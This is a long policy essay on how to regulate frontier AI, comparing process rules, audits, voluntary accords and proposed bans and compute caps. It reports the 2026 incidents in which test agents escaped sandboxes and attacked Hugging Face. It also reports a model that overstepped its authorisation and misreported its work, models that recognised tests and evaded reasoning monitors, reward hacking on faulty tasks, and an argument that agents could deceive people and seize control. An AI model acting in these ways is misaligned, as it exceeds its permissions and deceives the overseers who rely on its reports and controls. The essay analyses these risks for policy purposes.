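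The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. Several violations would cost more, and bad publicity might too, but the fine alone would rarely justify delaying a release. The latest reported version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace only state laws less strict than the bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

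### Private auditors and a voluntary accord

Two other Californian bills address the shortage of people who can check a developer's work. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection if victims sued them. This would encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also weaken the incentive liability gives them to prevent harm, because they would expect to pay for less of the harm they caused. The certifiers might also be lenient, as other auditors can be when the firms they check choose and pay them.

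Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 the same year. It would require auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, would cap anything or stop a developer from releasing a model.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is a process rule with no penalty, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company will therefore follow it only where it already wanted to take the step or fears embarrassment if it doesn't.

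### Leashes instead of guardrails

Cary Coglianese, co-author of the theory of management-based regulation, has since applied it to AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argue that politicians who call for "guardrails" are using the wrong metaphor. A guardrail is a fixed barrier along a known road, but AI includes driverless cars, hiring software, cancer screening and chatbots, which can each do harm in different ways and keep changing. A detailed rule written for one of these uses won't suit the next.

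They prefer the picture of a dog on a leash, which can explore while a person holds the other end. In regulation, the firm holds the leash by listing what could go wrong with its system, writing procedures to prevent it, checking whether they work, and revising them. Firms should do this, rather than the government, because they know far more about how they built the system and what it does.

One of their examples shows how a fixed rule can fail to achieve its purpose. A government might forbid AI developers to use race as a variable, to prevent discrimination. A model can still learn to discriminate by using postal codes, which often correlate with race. The ban could even make discrimination worse, because a developer that may not use data on race will find it harder to discover that its model treats people unequally.

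Another example is a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road at night. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her. The safety driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum think an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have suggested more testing at night. A legislator probably would not have written that requirement in advance.

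They accept fixed rules where everyone knows the right precaution. The government can, for instance, require chatbots to give a crisis line number to users who ask how to harm themselves. They don't trust firms to plan well unsupervised, and warn that without audits firms may "go through the motions". For more dangerous systems, they would consider closer monitoring or even having a regulator approve the firm's plan.

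Their evidence that such rules work comes from studies of other industries, Bennear's on toxic releases and another on safety plans for fruit juice. Neither shows much about frontier AI, where a developer that finds a serious hazard may have to delay its most valuable product.

### Principles first and rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) covers only frontier AI and discusses how specific its regulation should be. A principle states a goal, such as that models should be safe and secure, while a rule states what to do, such as testing for a particular ability by a particular method. Rules are easier to enforce, and a company knows when it has complied, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

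They advise starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts watch closely how developers apply them, and quickly hiring people who can do that work. The requirements should become more specific as knowledge grows. This advice assumes, among other things, that nobody yet understands the risks well, that many safety practices are new, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that regulators are better at judging a company's methods than at writing detailed instructions. They would accept more rules from the start if these assumptions turned out to be wrong.

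The proposal depends on close supervision because it also assumes that developers' interests differ from the public's. A developer free to interpret "safe" will tend to choose a reading that lets it release the model. The EU's arrangement is fairly close to the proposal, with a general duty in Article 55, more detail in the Code and an office that can question developers. California adopted the flexible part with much less supervision.

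Regulators can learn from accidents what to require. After the break-ins of 2026, a regulator could reasonably require developers to run models on machines with no route to the internet while the models practise cyberattacks. Two years earlier, it might not have known to ask for this. The rule would still govern how tests are run, and developers could run as many as they liked.

### Does the argument hold for a few large developers?

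AI as a whole fits Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for management-based regulation well, because its results are hard to measure and AI firms are varied and change quickly. For example, no single list of precautions would suit both the maker of a hiring program and the maker of a driverless car.

Frontier developers are much more alike. The European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers". These companies train similar neural networks on similar chips, and those that signed the Code assess the same four risks. Differences between firms are therefore a poor reason to let each write its own precautions. A single rule on guarding model weights, for example, could apply to all of them.

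Coglianese and Crum could reply that the variety is within each model, since people use the same chatbot for medical questions, programming and thousands of other things. That is a good argument against trying to list every harm a chatbot might do. It is weaker for the catastrophic risks, because a regulator worried about biological weapons needs to examine only a small part of what the model can do.

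The argument from rapid change is stronger. A test for chatbots that only answer questions would miss much of what an agent can do with a computer and several hours to work. Catastrophes are also as rare in AI as in chemical plants, so results are hard to measure where they matter most. Tests of a model's abilities help, but a good score means only that the testers found no danger.

Frontier developers also know far more about their models than outsiders do, as the theory requires. But a race to release the best model could easily make both planning and carrying out the plan unprofitable, and the government would then have to enforce both.

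The small number of developers makes such enforcement practical. If ten developers each released four major models a year, a regulator would receive 40 reports. A staff of 100 experts could form 20 teams of five, and each team would have six months for every report. The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees thousands of meat plants, could never have given each plan that much attention. So for frontier AI, Coglianese and Crum's reasoning supports stricter rules than the present ones, under which a regulator would examine each plan before release and could reject it. Hiring 100 experts would be difficult, since the developers want the same people and can pay them more. A six-month review would also delay each release, so the regulator would have to work faster or start while the model was still in training.

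None of this settles whether a government should limit frontier AI. Coglianese and Crum's best examples concern rules about how to build a system, where a regulator that doesn't understand the technology may require the wrong thing. A government can forbid an activity without that understanding, but it needs to know what the activity is worth. On this point, Coglianese and Crum object that fixed barriers would deprive society of useful discoveries.

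The weight of that objection depends on how much harm a ban would prevent. Coglianese and Crum suggest deciding whether an AI tool needs a leash by asking what is the worst it could do. Their examples are a film recommendation service that loses customers, a chatbot that insults people and a pizza-delivery robot that causes a road accident. Banning any of these would probably do more harm than good. They also mention a tool that defies both its maker and the regulator, which they compare to a dog that refuses to obey, and they would match the strength of the leash to the danger. That is sensible if a strong enough leash exists. If the best known precautions would leave most of the danger in place, requiring them would achieve little. Coglianese and Crum do not try to estimate how much harm frontier AI would still do if its developers took every precaution they knew.

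## Have safety processes held frontier developers back?

Safety processes have delayed frontier developers by weeks at a time, usually after an accident. In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models, and it abandoned a new model shortly before its planned release. Anthropic also suspended part of its training. OpenAI has since resumed, and Anthropic had restarted most of its suspended training by the end of August. Each company decided for itself when to stop and resume, so we know much less about whether a safety process could hold back a developer that wanted to continue.

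### What went wrong in the tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. They escaped, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not find out until about a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

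Isolation should have prevented the attack, and monitoring should have caught it early. But OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it thought most dangerous and had not covered every run in which a model could use software tools, as it admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A meat plant makes the same kind of mistake when its hazard analysis leaves out the cooling line.

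On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet, while the instructions said the models had no access. Someone should have checked the connection before the test began. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. It had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only afterwards.

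A few days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a check for open connections would not have helped. The test needed clear instructions about what was off limits and real-time monitoring by a person or a program.

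Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system, and blamed an independent testing company for setting up the test wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Google has also disclosed a breach during testing.

Outside testing is a safety process, and the EU's Code of Practice usually requires it. Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to find the most harmful things it can do, then run the same test hundreds or thousands of times. Each run carries a small risk. This risk isn't a good reason to stop testing, but a law that requires more tests also needs rules for how to run them.

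### Why the companies stopped

The main stoppages of 2026 had different causes.

| Stoppage | What prompted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks, April | Its own quality checks | Ended after about a month |
| OpenAI pauses some training, late July | The Hugging Face attack | Ended after two weeks, but the largest run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training tasks, summer | The break-ins during tests | Most training had resumed by 31 August |
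| OpenAI halts work on Astra that falls short of new security standards, 7 August | A written rule, after worrying test results | OpenAI released Astra in September |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | An agent's escape on 20 September | Ended on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

The work on Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, is the clearest case of a written rule causing a delay. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one way for a model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for Astra, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter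 security controls.

The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This may have been the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI was acting on what the model might do.

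On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and declared its new safeguards good enough for release. A spokesperson told Fortune that the release was delayed by some weeks, partly because of the pause after the Hugging Face attack, so the framework accounts for only part of the delay. OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided the safeguards met the standard.

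The earlier pause was a response to an accident. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. OpenAI used the time to improve isolation and extend its monitoring. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. The pause only postponed training, but the added monitoring may slightly reduce the amount of training for years.

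The improvements did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent that should have had no internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. It was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since tightening its security (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

OpenAI's safety case for this work assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The monitoring did raise an alert, but the run did not stop automatically, as it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August OpenAI had announced that its teams should pause an activity if they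 could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, staff took about five times as long as the procedure allowed.

The agent apparently did little harm, but OpenAI stopped all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models and permanently abandoned the affected model. It said it did so because the safety case had failed. Safety cases should work this way, because permission to continue should lapse when an assumption behind it turns out to be false.

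Outside pressure may have contributed to the pause. The announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and lawmakers and technical experts were already urging the companies to slow down, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Outsiders can't tell how long OpenAI would have paused without that pressure.

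OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's figure of 11 days, which seems to count from the day of the escape. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause later, so other work may have stopped for less than a week. OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before training resumed.

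No outsider had to confirm that the systems were safe before OpenAI resumed training. On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

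### A model that failed its tests

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests showed that the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

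This is good evidence that a test can stop a product, because OpenAI does not attribute the decision to an accident. But OpenAI announced the decision three days after disclosing the September escape, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing. A model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a worse product. Coglianese and Lazer's theory predicts that firms will carry out a safety plan when it benefits them, so the decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle dangers that its customers would never notice, such as those that affect only other people.

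OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. According to the system card, OpenAI's published report on the model's tests, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting its work, which resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still be better than GPT-6.1, since the card compares it with the original model.

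### What Anthropic stopped

In April 2026, before any of the break-ins, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month because it was making new ones faster than it could check them. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on thousands of tasks, each with software that scores its attempts. If the scoring is faulty, the model can earn rewards by cheating. Staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems and put them back into use only after fixing them.

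Anthropic's own checks prompted the freeze, which interrupted work the company wanted to do. There is some evidence that such checks matter. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks, and in simulated cybersecurity tests the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less in the same simulations. But the company ran this experiment on its own models, and it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms.

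After the July incidents, Anthropic paused cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training tasks. In a 31 August post, it reported that it had resumed the tests and most of the reinforcement learning. Some high-risk tasks were still on hold pending manual review or an improved monitor. Neither this post nor OpenAI's August posts cite a legal duty as the reason for stopping.

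### Promises that depend on competitors

Both companies have paused some work, but they have also made their written promises to pause more flexible. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped this pledge in February 2026, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

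Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. This is a reasonable concern, because the total risk may rise if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its customers. But the old pledge was meant for the moment when a dangerous model would be profitable, which is also when a rival is most likely to be close behind. The new version therefore releases Anthropic from its pledge when keeping it would lose the company the most business.

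OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework now allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could do so only after determining for itself that the risks had really changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and after publicly announcing the adjustment.

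Competition hasn't prevented every pause. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as in a "heated battle" for business customers, yet both stopped some work in the summer of 2026. Both had just had embarrassing accidents, so neither gave the other much of a competitive advantage by pausing. We have not seen what happens when one has a reason to stop and the other does not. Anthropic distinguishes between decisions that a single company can make and arrangements to stop an industry-wide race, and it wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of slowing down together.

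### Do developers follow their own frameworks?

Most independent scores only indirectly measure whether safety processes have held frontier developers back. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the American government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. The researchers relied on what companies had made public, so a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would have scored badly.

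Two other assessments graded the companies' safety practices. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated how developers managed risk. Anthropic scored highest with 35%, and OpenAI received 33%. That December, the Future of Life Institute published an edition of its *AI Safety Index*, for which eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so the results call for some caution, although the experts assigned the grades.

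A company that has promised very little can keep every promise and still score badly on such an index, while another can score well by publishing an impressive framework that its staff ignore. To find out whether staff follow a framework, someone has to look at what they do, as METR and Redwood began to do at OpenAI. The 20 September incident is more useful evidence than any of the grades, because readers can compare a particular procedure with the time staff took to act.

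California's SB 53 has made some of these promises legally binding. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company's framework required at that level. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the requirement only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

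The allegation is unproven, and OpenAI's reading may be right. But the dispute shows one difficulty in enforcing rules that companies write for themselves. A developer can write a vague sentence and later explain what it meant, and only the state attorney general can sue over the result. If a regulator had reviewed the framework before approving it, it could have asked for clearer wording.

### Why the processes have not done more

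Even a developer that wanted to stop a dangerous model might not recognise one. In its assessment of the summer incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a test that gives the model a task with no permitted solution, to see whether it will break the rules.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a similar test with off-limits targets as decoys. Its older model GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of the runs that simulated the original test, while Astra never did. This may be a great improvement, or Astra may have left the decoys alone because it recognised that it was being tested. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra showed, and in some tests the newer model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that if scores stay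 level while the tests become easier to recognise, developers are losing ground.

A bad result is therefore easier to trust than a good one. GPT-6.1's failure gave OpenAI a solid reason to hold the model back, but a pass would have been a weaker reason to release it.

A shortage of qualified outside evaluators may be another reason. METR reviewed OpenAI's systems and was due to review Anthropic's incidents, so the two leading developers were relying on the same small organisation. Some outside evaluators failed to keep their test environments sealed. This may reflect carelessness rather than a lack of skilled people, but more audits would not help much if the auditors made the same mistakes.

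Developers also supply most of the evidence about themselves. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it might never have found that activity without the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. Transluce, an outside research firm, reported signs of other attempted attacks by agents that seemed to be OpenAI's, which OpenAI had not confirmed as of September. The record would also miss a developer that skipped a test and had no accident, or one that quietly gave up a dangerous project because its framework forbade it, so it could make developers look better or worse than they are.

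Supporters of process rules can answer that mandatory checks have barely begun. The Hugging Face attack came before the European Commission could fine anyone, and California still requires no outside audit. The failure of Piper Alpha's permit system led Britain to require safety cases, and the failures of 2026 might likewise lead to stronger requirements.

Mandatory checks would help with some of these problems more than others. If a rule bound every developer, one that stopped would lose less ground, at least to rivals under the same law. A regulator with the power to refuse a model would also end developers' grading of themselves. But it would have to use the existing tests and hire reviewers from the same small group of experts.

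## What would a limit on frontier AI restrict, and why do its supporters want one?

Proposals to limit frontier AI restrict different things, including what a system can do, how much computing power goes into it, where the chips run and how fast developers move. Supporters of the strictest proposals argue that nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced AI safe, or how to check that it is, and that the first serious failure might be permanent. They therefore don't think better tests or tougher inspectors would be enough. Their argument is strongest for AI agents that can plan far ahead and outwit the people testing them, and weaker as a reason to stop every model above a certain size.

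### Superintelligence and the largest models

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, goes further than any other American proposal. It would halt certain dangerous capabilities, in addition to the permanent ban and the temporary pause.

According to the sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, an AI system counts as superintelligence if it exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The Los Angeles Times says the second criterion covers systems able to plan and execute such a catastrophe. A program that could design a deadly virus but could not use it might therefore not count as superintelligence, although the sponsors would also halt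 AI that can develop biochemical weapons.

The sponsors' description of the ban changed during September. In an earlier summary, quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the ban covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, the description no longer included "match", so it did not clearly cover an AI that only equalled people, a difference that could matter soon. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, and the company's president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

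The sponsors also want to halt AI's ability to develop new AI in place of human researchers. Casar told reporters that the bill targets this "recursive self-improvement", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If each model can build a better one without human help, developers may have no time to study one model before the next arrives.

The pause applies above 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 to train in 2022, so the pause would stop new models far smaller than today's best. The head of the new department would adjust the cap every year. The president chooses cabinet members and can dismiss them, so the cap would depend partly on who was president. In September Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He was using the word as a new name for AI in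 general, but a department head who shared his enthusiasm would be unlikely to keep the cap low. The permanent ban would be harder to weaken, because only Congress could repeal it.

The penalties are far harsher than those in the European and Californian laws. Tom's Guide reports that company decision-makers who recklessly violate the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could individuals acting on their own. The sponsors compare these prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved and lose its authorisation to operate. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty", which would force a company to dissolve.

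Prison makes some economic sense as a penalty, because fines deter too little when the possible harm far exceeds the company's assets. A prison sentence threatens the people who make the decision, however little the company is worth. The offence requires recklessness, so a manager who had good reason to think a model was legal would probably not go to prison.

The bill was still in committee in the autumn of 2026, and the Los Angeles Times thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

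### A worldwide cap

An American law can't stop a developer in another country. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty meant to solve this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a coalition of countries that limits the size of training runs and bans research that brings superintelligence closer.

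The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the American bill's figure. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23, so the cap falls between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Developers also could not use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. They could do training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations if they declared them and accepted monitoring. People could keep using the AI they already have.

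The coalition would check compliance by tracking AI chips. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip. At 10^15 operations a second each, 16 chips would need about two years of non-stop work to reach the cap of 10^24, so someone with a cluster small enough to go unregistered could break the cap only very slowly. It is unclear whether such a limit would still work as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

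Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### Data centres

Sanders's Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214 in the Senate, H.R. 9442 in the House) would instead restrict a physical input to AI by halting the building of new data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law.

Inspectors can easily find buildings, but a moratorium on constructing data centres is a blunt way to prevent a dangerous training run. It would slow the growth of all AI without stopping any particular model. A developer that already had 100,000 chips could still do 10^26 operations in about 12 days, while a hospital that wanted more computing power to read X-rays might have to wait, because harmless uses rely on the same data centres.

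The moratorium could also work as a bargaining tool. AI companies want to build, so they would have a reason to support a safety law that ended it. But if Congress couldn't agree on such a law, the temporary halt would become permanent by default.

### The speed of progress

Some people in the industry want to slow development without setting a point at which it must stop. Examples include the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei proposed outside evaluators who would work inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which are a process rule. The limit would come from the industry coordination, which no single company can bring about alone.

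Supporters want to limit the speed of AI progress because safety work takes time. Suppose AI abilities double every six months and evaluators need a year to develop a good test. By the time the test is ready, the newest models are four times as capable as the ones it was built for. If abilities doubled every two years instead, the newest models would be only about 1.4 times as capable.

A speed limit might, for example, bar each developer from more than tripling its training compute from one year to the next. A developer that had used 10^26 operations could use up to 3 × 10^26 the next year and 9 × 10^26 the year after. Developers could still reach any level of compute eventually, so a speed limit helps only if somebody uses the extra time to make AI safer. Companies may also need government permission to agree on a pace, because competitors who jointly hold back their products can break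 antitrust law.

### Uses

The limits already in force restrict what people do with AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned social scoring, which means treating people unfairly in one setting because of unrelated behaviour in another. It also bans indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases, and reading people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. From 2 December 2026, the bans also cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who have not consented.

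These uses do harm even when the technology works well. A more accurate program for reading employees' emotions would be more intrusive, so requiring more thorough testing would not help. The European Union also sets a higher maximum fine for these violations (7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher) than for a frontier developer that skips its safety duties (3% or €15 million).

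However, Article 5 does not limit the size of the models that developers can train. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations in a data centre it already owns and sell it to European schools as a tutor. The proposals would treat this plan very differently.

| Limit | Could the developer go ahead? |
|---|---|
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Yes, unless the model outperformed people in most domains or could disempower humanity |
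| Pause in the same bill | No, until the new department had its staff and rules |
| Worldwide cap of 10^24 operations | No |
| Data-centre moratorium | Yes, because the building already exists |
| Speed limit of three times a year | Yes, if last year's total was at least 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Article 5 | Yes, but the tutor could not read pupils' emotions |

### The argument for stopping

The case for a limit that no amount of care can satisfy rests on five premises.

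1. A process rule can make AI safe only if somebody knows which precautions work.
2. Somebody also has to be able to check that they have worked before the system can do serious harm.
3. For sufficiently advanced AI, nobody can yet do either.
4. A serious failure might be impossible to undo.
5. Competing companies will not all stop voluntarily.

If all five are true, even the greatest care leaves a great deal of risk, so requiring more care will not solve the problem. This resembles the version of the five-project example in which even the best project cost society more than it brought in, so the best cap was zero.

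Some people who build these systems accept the argument. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in support of the bill that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the bill's sponsors that the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. Both know the technology well, but people who sign statements are not a random sample of AI researchers.

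Supporters sometimes use arguments that would justify much less than a ban. Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", according to Senator Sanders's office. Food trucks are subject to hygiene rules and inspections, so treating AI the same way would only mean more rules about how the work is done.

### Does anyone know which precautions work?

Engineers could explain the Bhopal gas leak because they knew how methyl isocyanate reacts with water. AI developers have no comparable theory for their models. They train a network until it performs well, and they can't read its billions of weights to find out what it will do in a new situation. Anthropic admitted that its checks had not revealed how badly its models might behave in the summer of 2026.

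Coglianese and Lazer's solution of making firms study their own hazards works only when the firm knows more than the government. If the firm doesn't know which precautions work either, even a careful plan will consist of guesses.

Opponents of a ban have a better answer, which is that a regulator could refuse every advanced model until its developer showed that it was safe. This rule would have the same effect as a ban until a developer could show this. The bill itself would require approval for advanced models short of superintelligence.

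The weakness of this answer is that regulators make mistakes, as the Ministry of Defence did when it accepted the Nimrod's safety case. A developer with a persuasive but mistaken argument might get its model approved, which could not happen under a ban. So the choice between a ban and a strict approval rule depends partly on how often regulators would accept a bad argument and how much harm would result.

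Opponents also say that engineers learn to make things safe by building them. Britain learned a great deal from the Piper Alpha disaster, and OpenAI found new flaws in its own systems after its agents had escaped. A long pause would mean fewer such lessons. Supporters can reply that researchers have barely begun to understand existing models and could study them for years. That is reasonable, but some problems may appear only in more capable systems, and researchers would have to build such a system, or something close to it, to study them.

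### Can anyone test an advanced agent?

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that some AI agents cannot be tested both safely and usefully. It focuses on agents that plan over long periods, especially those trained to maximise a reward. People control such an agent by deciding when to reward it. A capable enough agent could secure more reward in the long run by taking over whatever supplies the reward and preventing anyone from interfering. It would therefore have an incentive to deceive people and take away their control, although nobody wanted this.

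Suppose a developer wants to test whether its agent would escape human control if it had the chance. The developer could give it a real opportunity, but if the agent failed the test, it would escape. The developer could instead set up a fake opportunity, but a capable agent might recognise the fake, behave well, and wait for a real one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should strictly control the resources for making them.

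A fake test might reveal little if the agent recognises it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance an agent would seize control if it could. If the test catches 90% of such agents, a pass lowers the chance to about 2%. But if such an agent recognises the test 95% of the time, the test catches only 5% of them, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 19%.

Running the test many times may help. If a dangerous agent had an independent 5% chance of being fooled by each test, it would have less than a 1% chance of passing 100 of them. But the tests are probably not independent, because an agent that has learned what fake opportunities look like may recognise all 100. Opponents of a ban therefore need tests that differ in ways the agent can't learn, or a method that doesn't depend on behaviour. Researchers are trying to read a model's intentions from its internal workings,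 but they can't yet do this reliably enough to certify an advanced agent.

Events in 2026 partly fit both halves of the dilemma. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a real opportunity to escape and took it. In OpenAI's later test with decoys, Astra may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. But the same test caught GPT-5.6 Sol without putting anyone at risk, so the dilemma does not yet apply to every frontier model.

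Cohen and colleagues' argument also covers less than the bill does. It concerns agents with long-term goals, and many large models only answer questions or write text. By itself, the argument supports banning a certain kind of agent rather than pausing everything above 10^25 operations. But the difference between such agents and other large models is shrinking, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train their best models to carry out long tasks.

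### Would a failure be permanent?

Supporters of a ban don't want to wait for an accident to show which rules are needed, as governments did with chemicals and offshore oil. A chemical leak ends when the tank is empty, but an AI system that had copied its weights to computers around the world might keep running after its developer switched off the original. If it were also better than people at planning and hacking, people might never regain control.

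In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is unlikely. They expect organisations to adopt AI over decades, and most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. A system that misunderstood its instructions would probably fail at something minor first, and people would fix it or stop using it. They prefer making society more resilient, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks, because that helps even if nobody can predict which AI will cause trouble.

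The break-ins of 2026 are evidence for and against this view. The agents failed while the damage was limited, and the developers responded. But the agents got out during testing, when nobody had chosen to deploy them, so customers' caution offered no protection. A much more capable system could also have done far more harm in the week before OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face.

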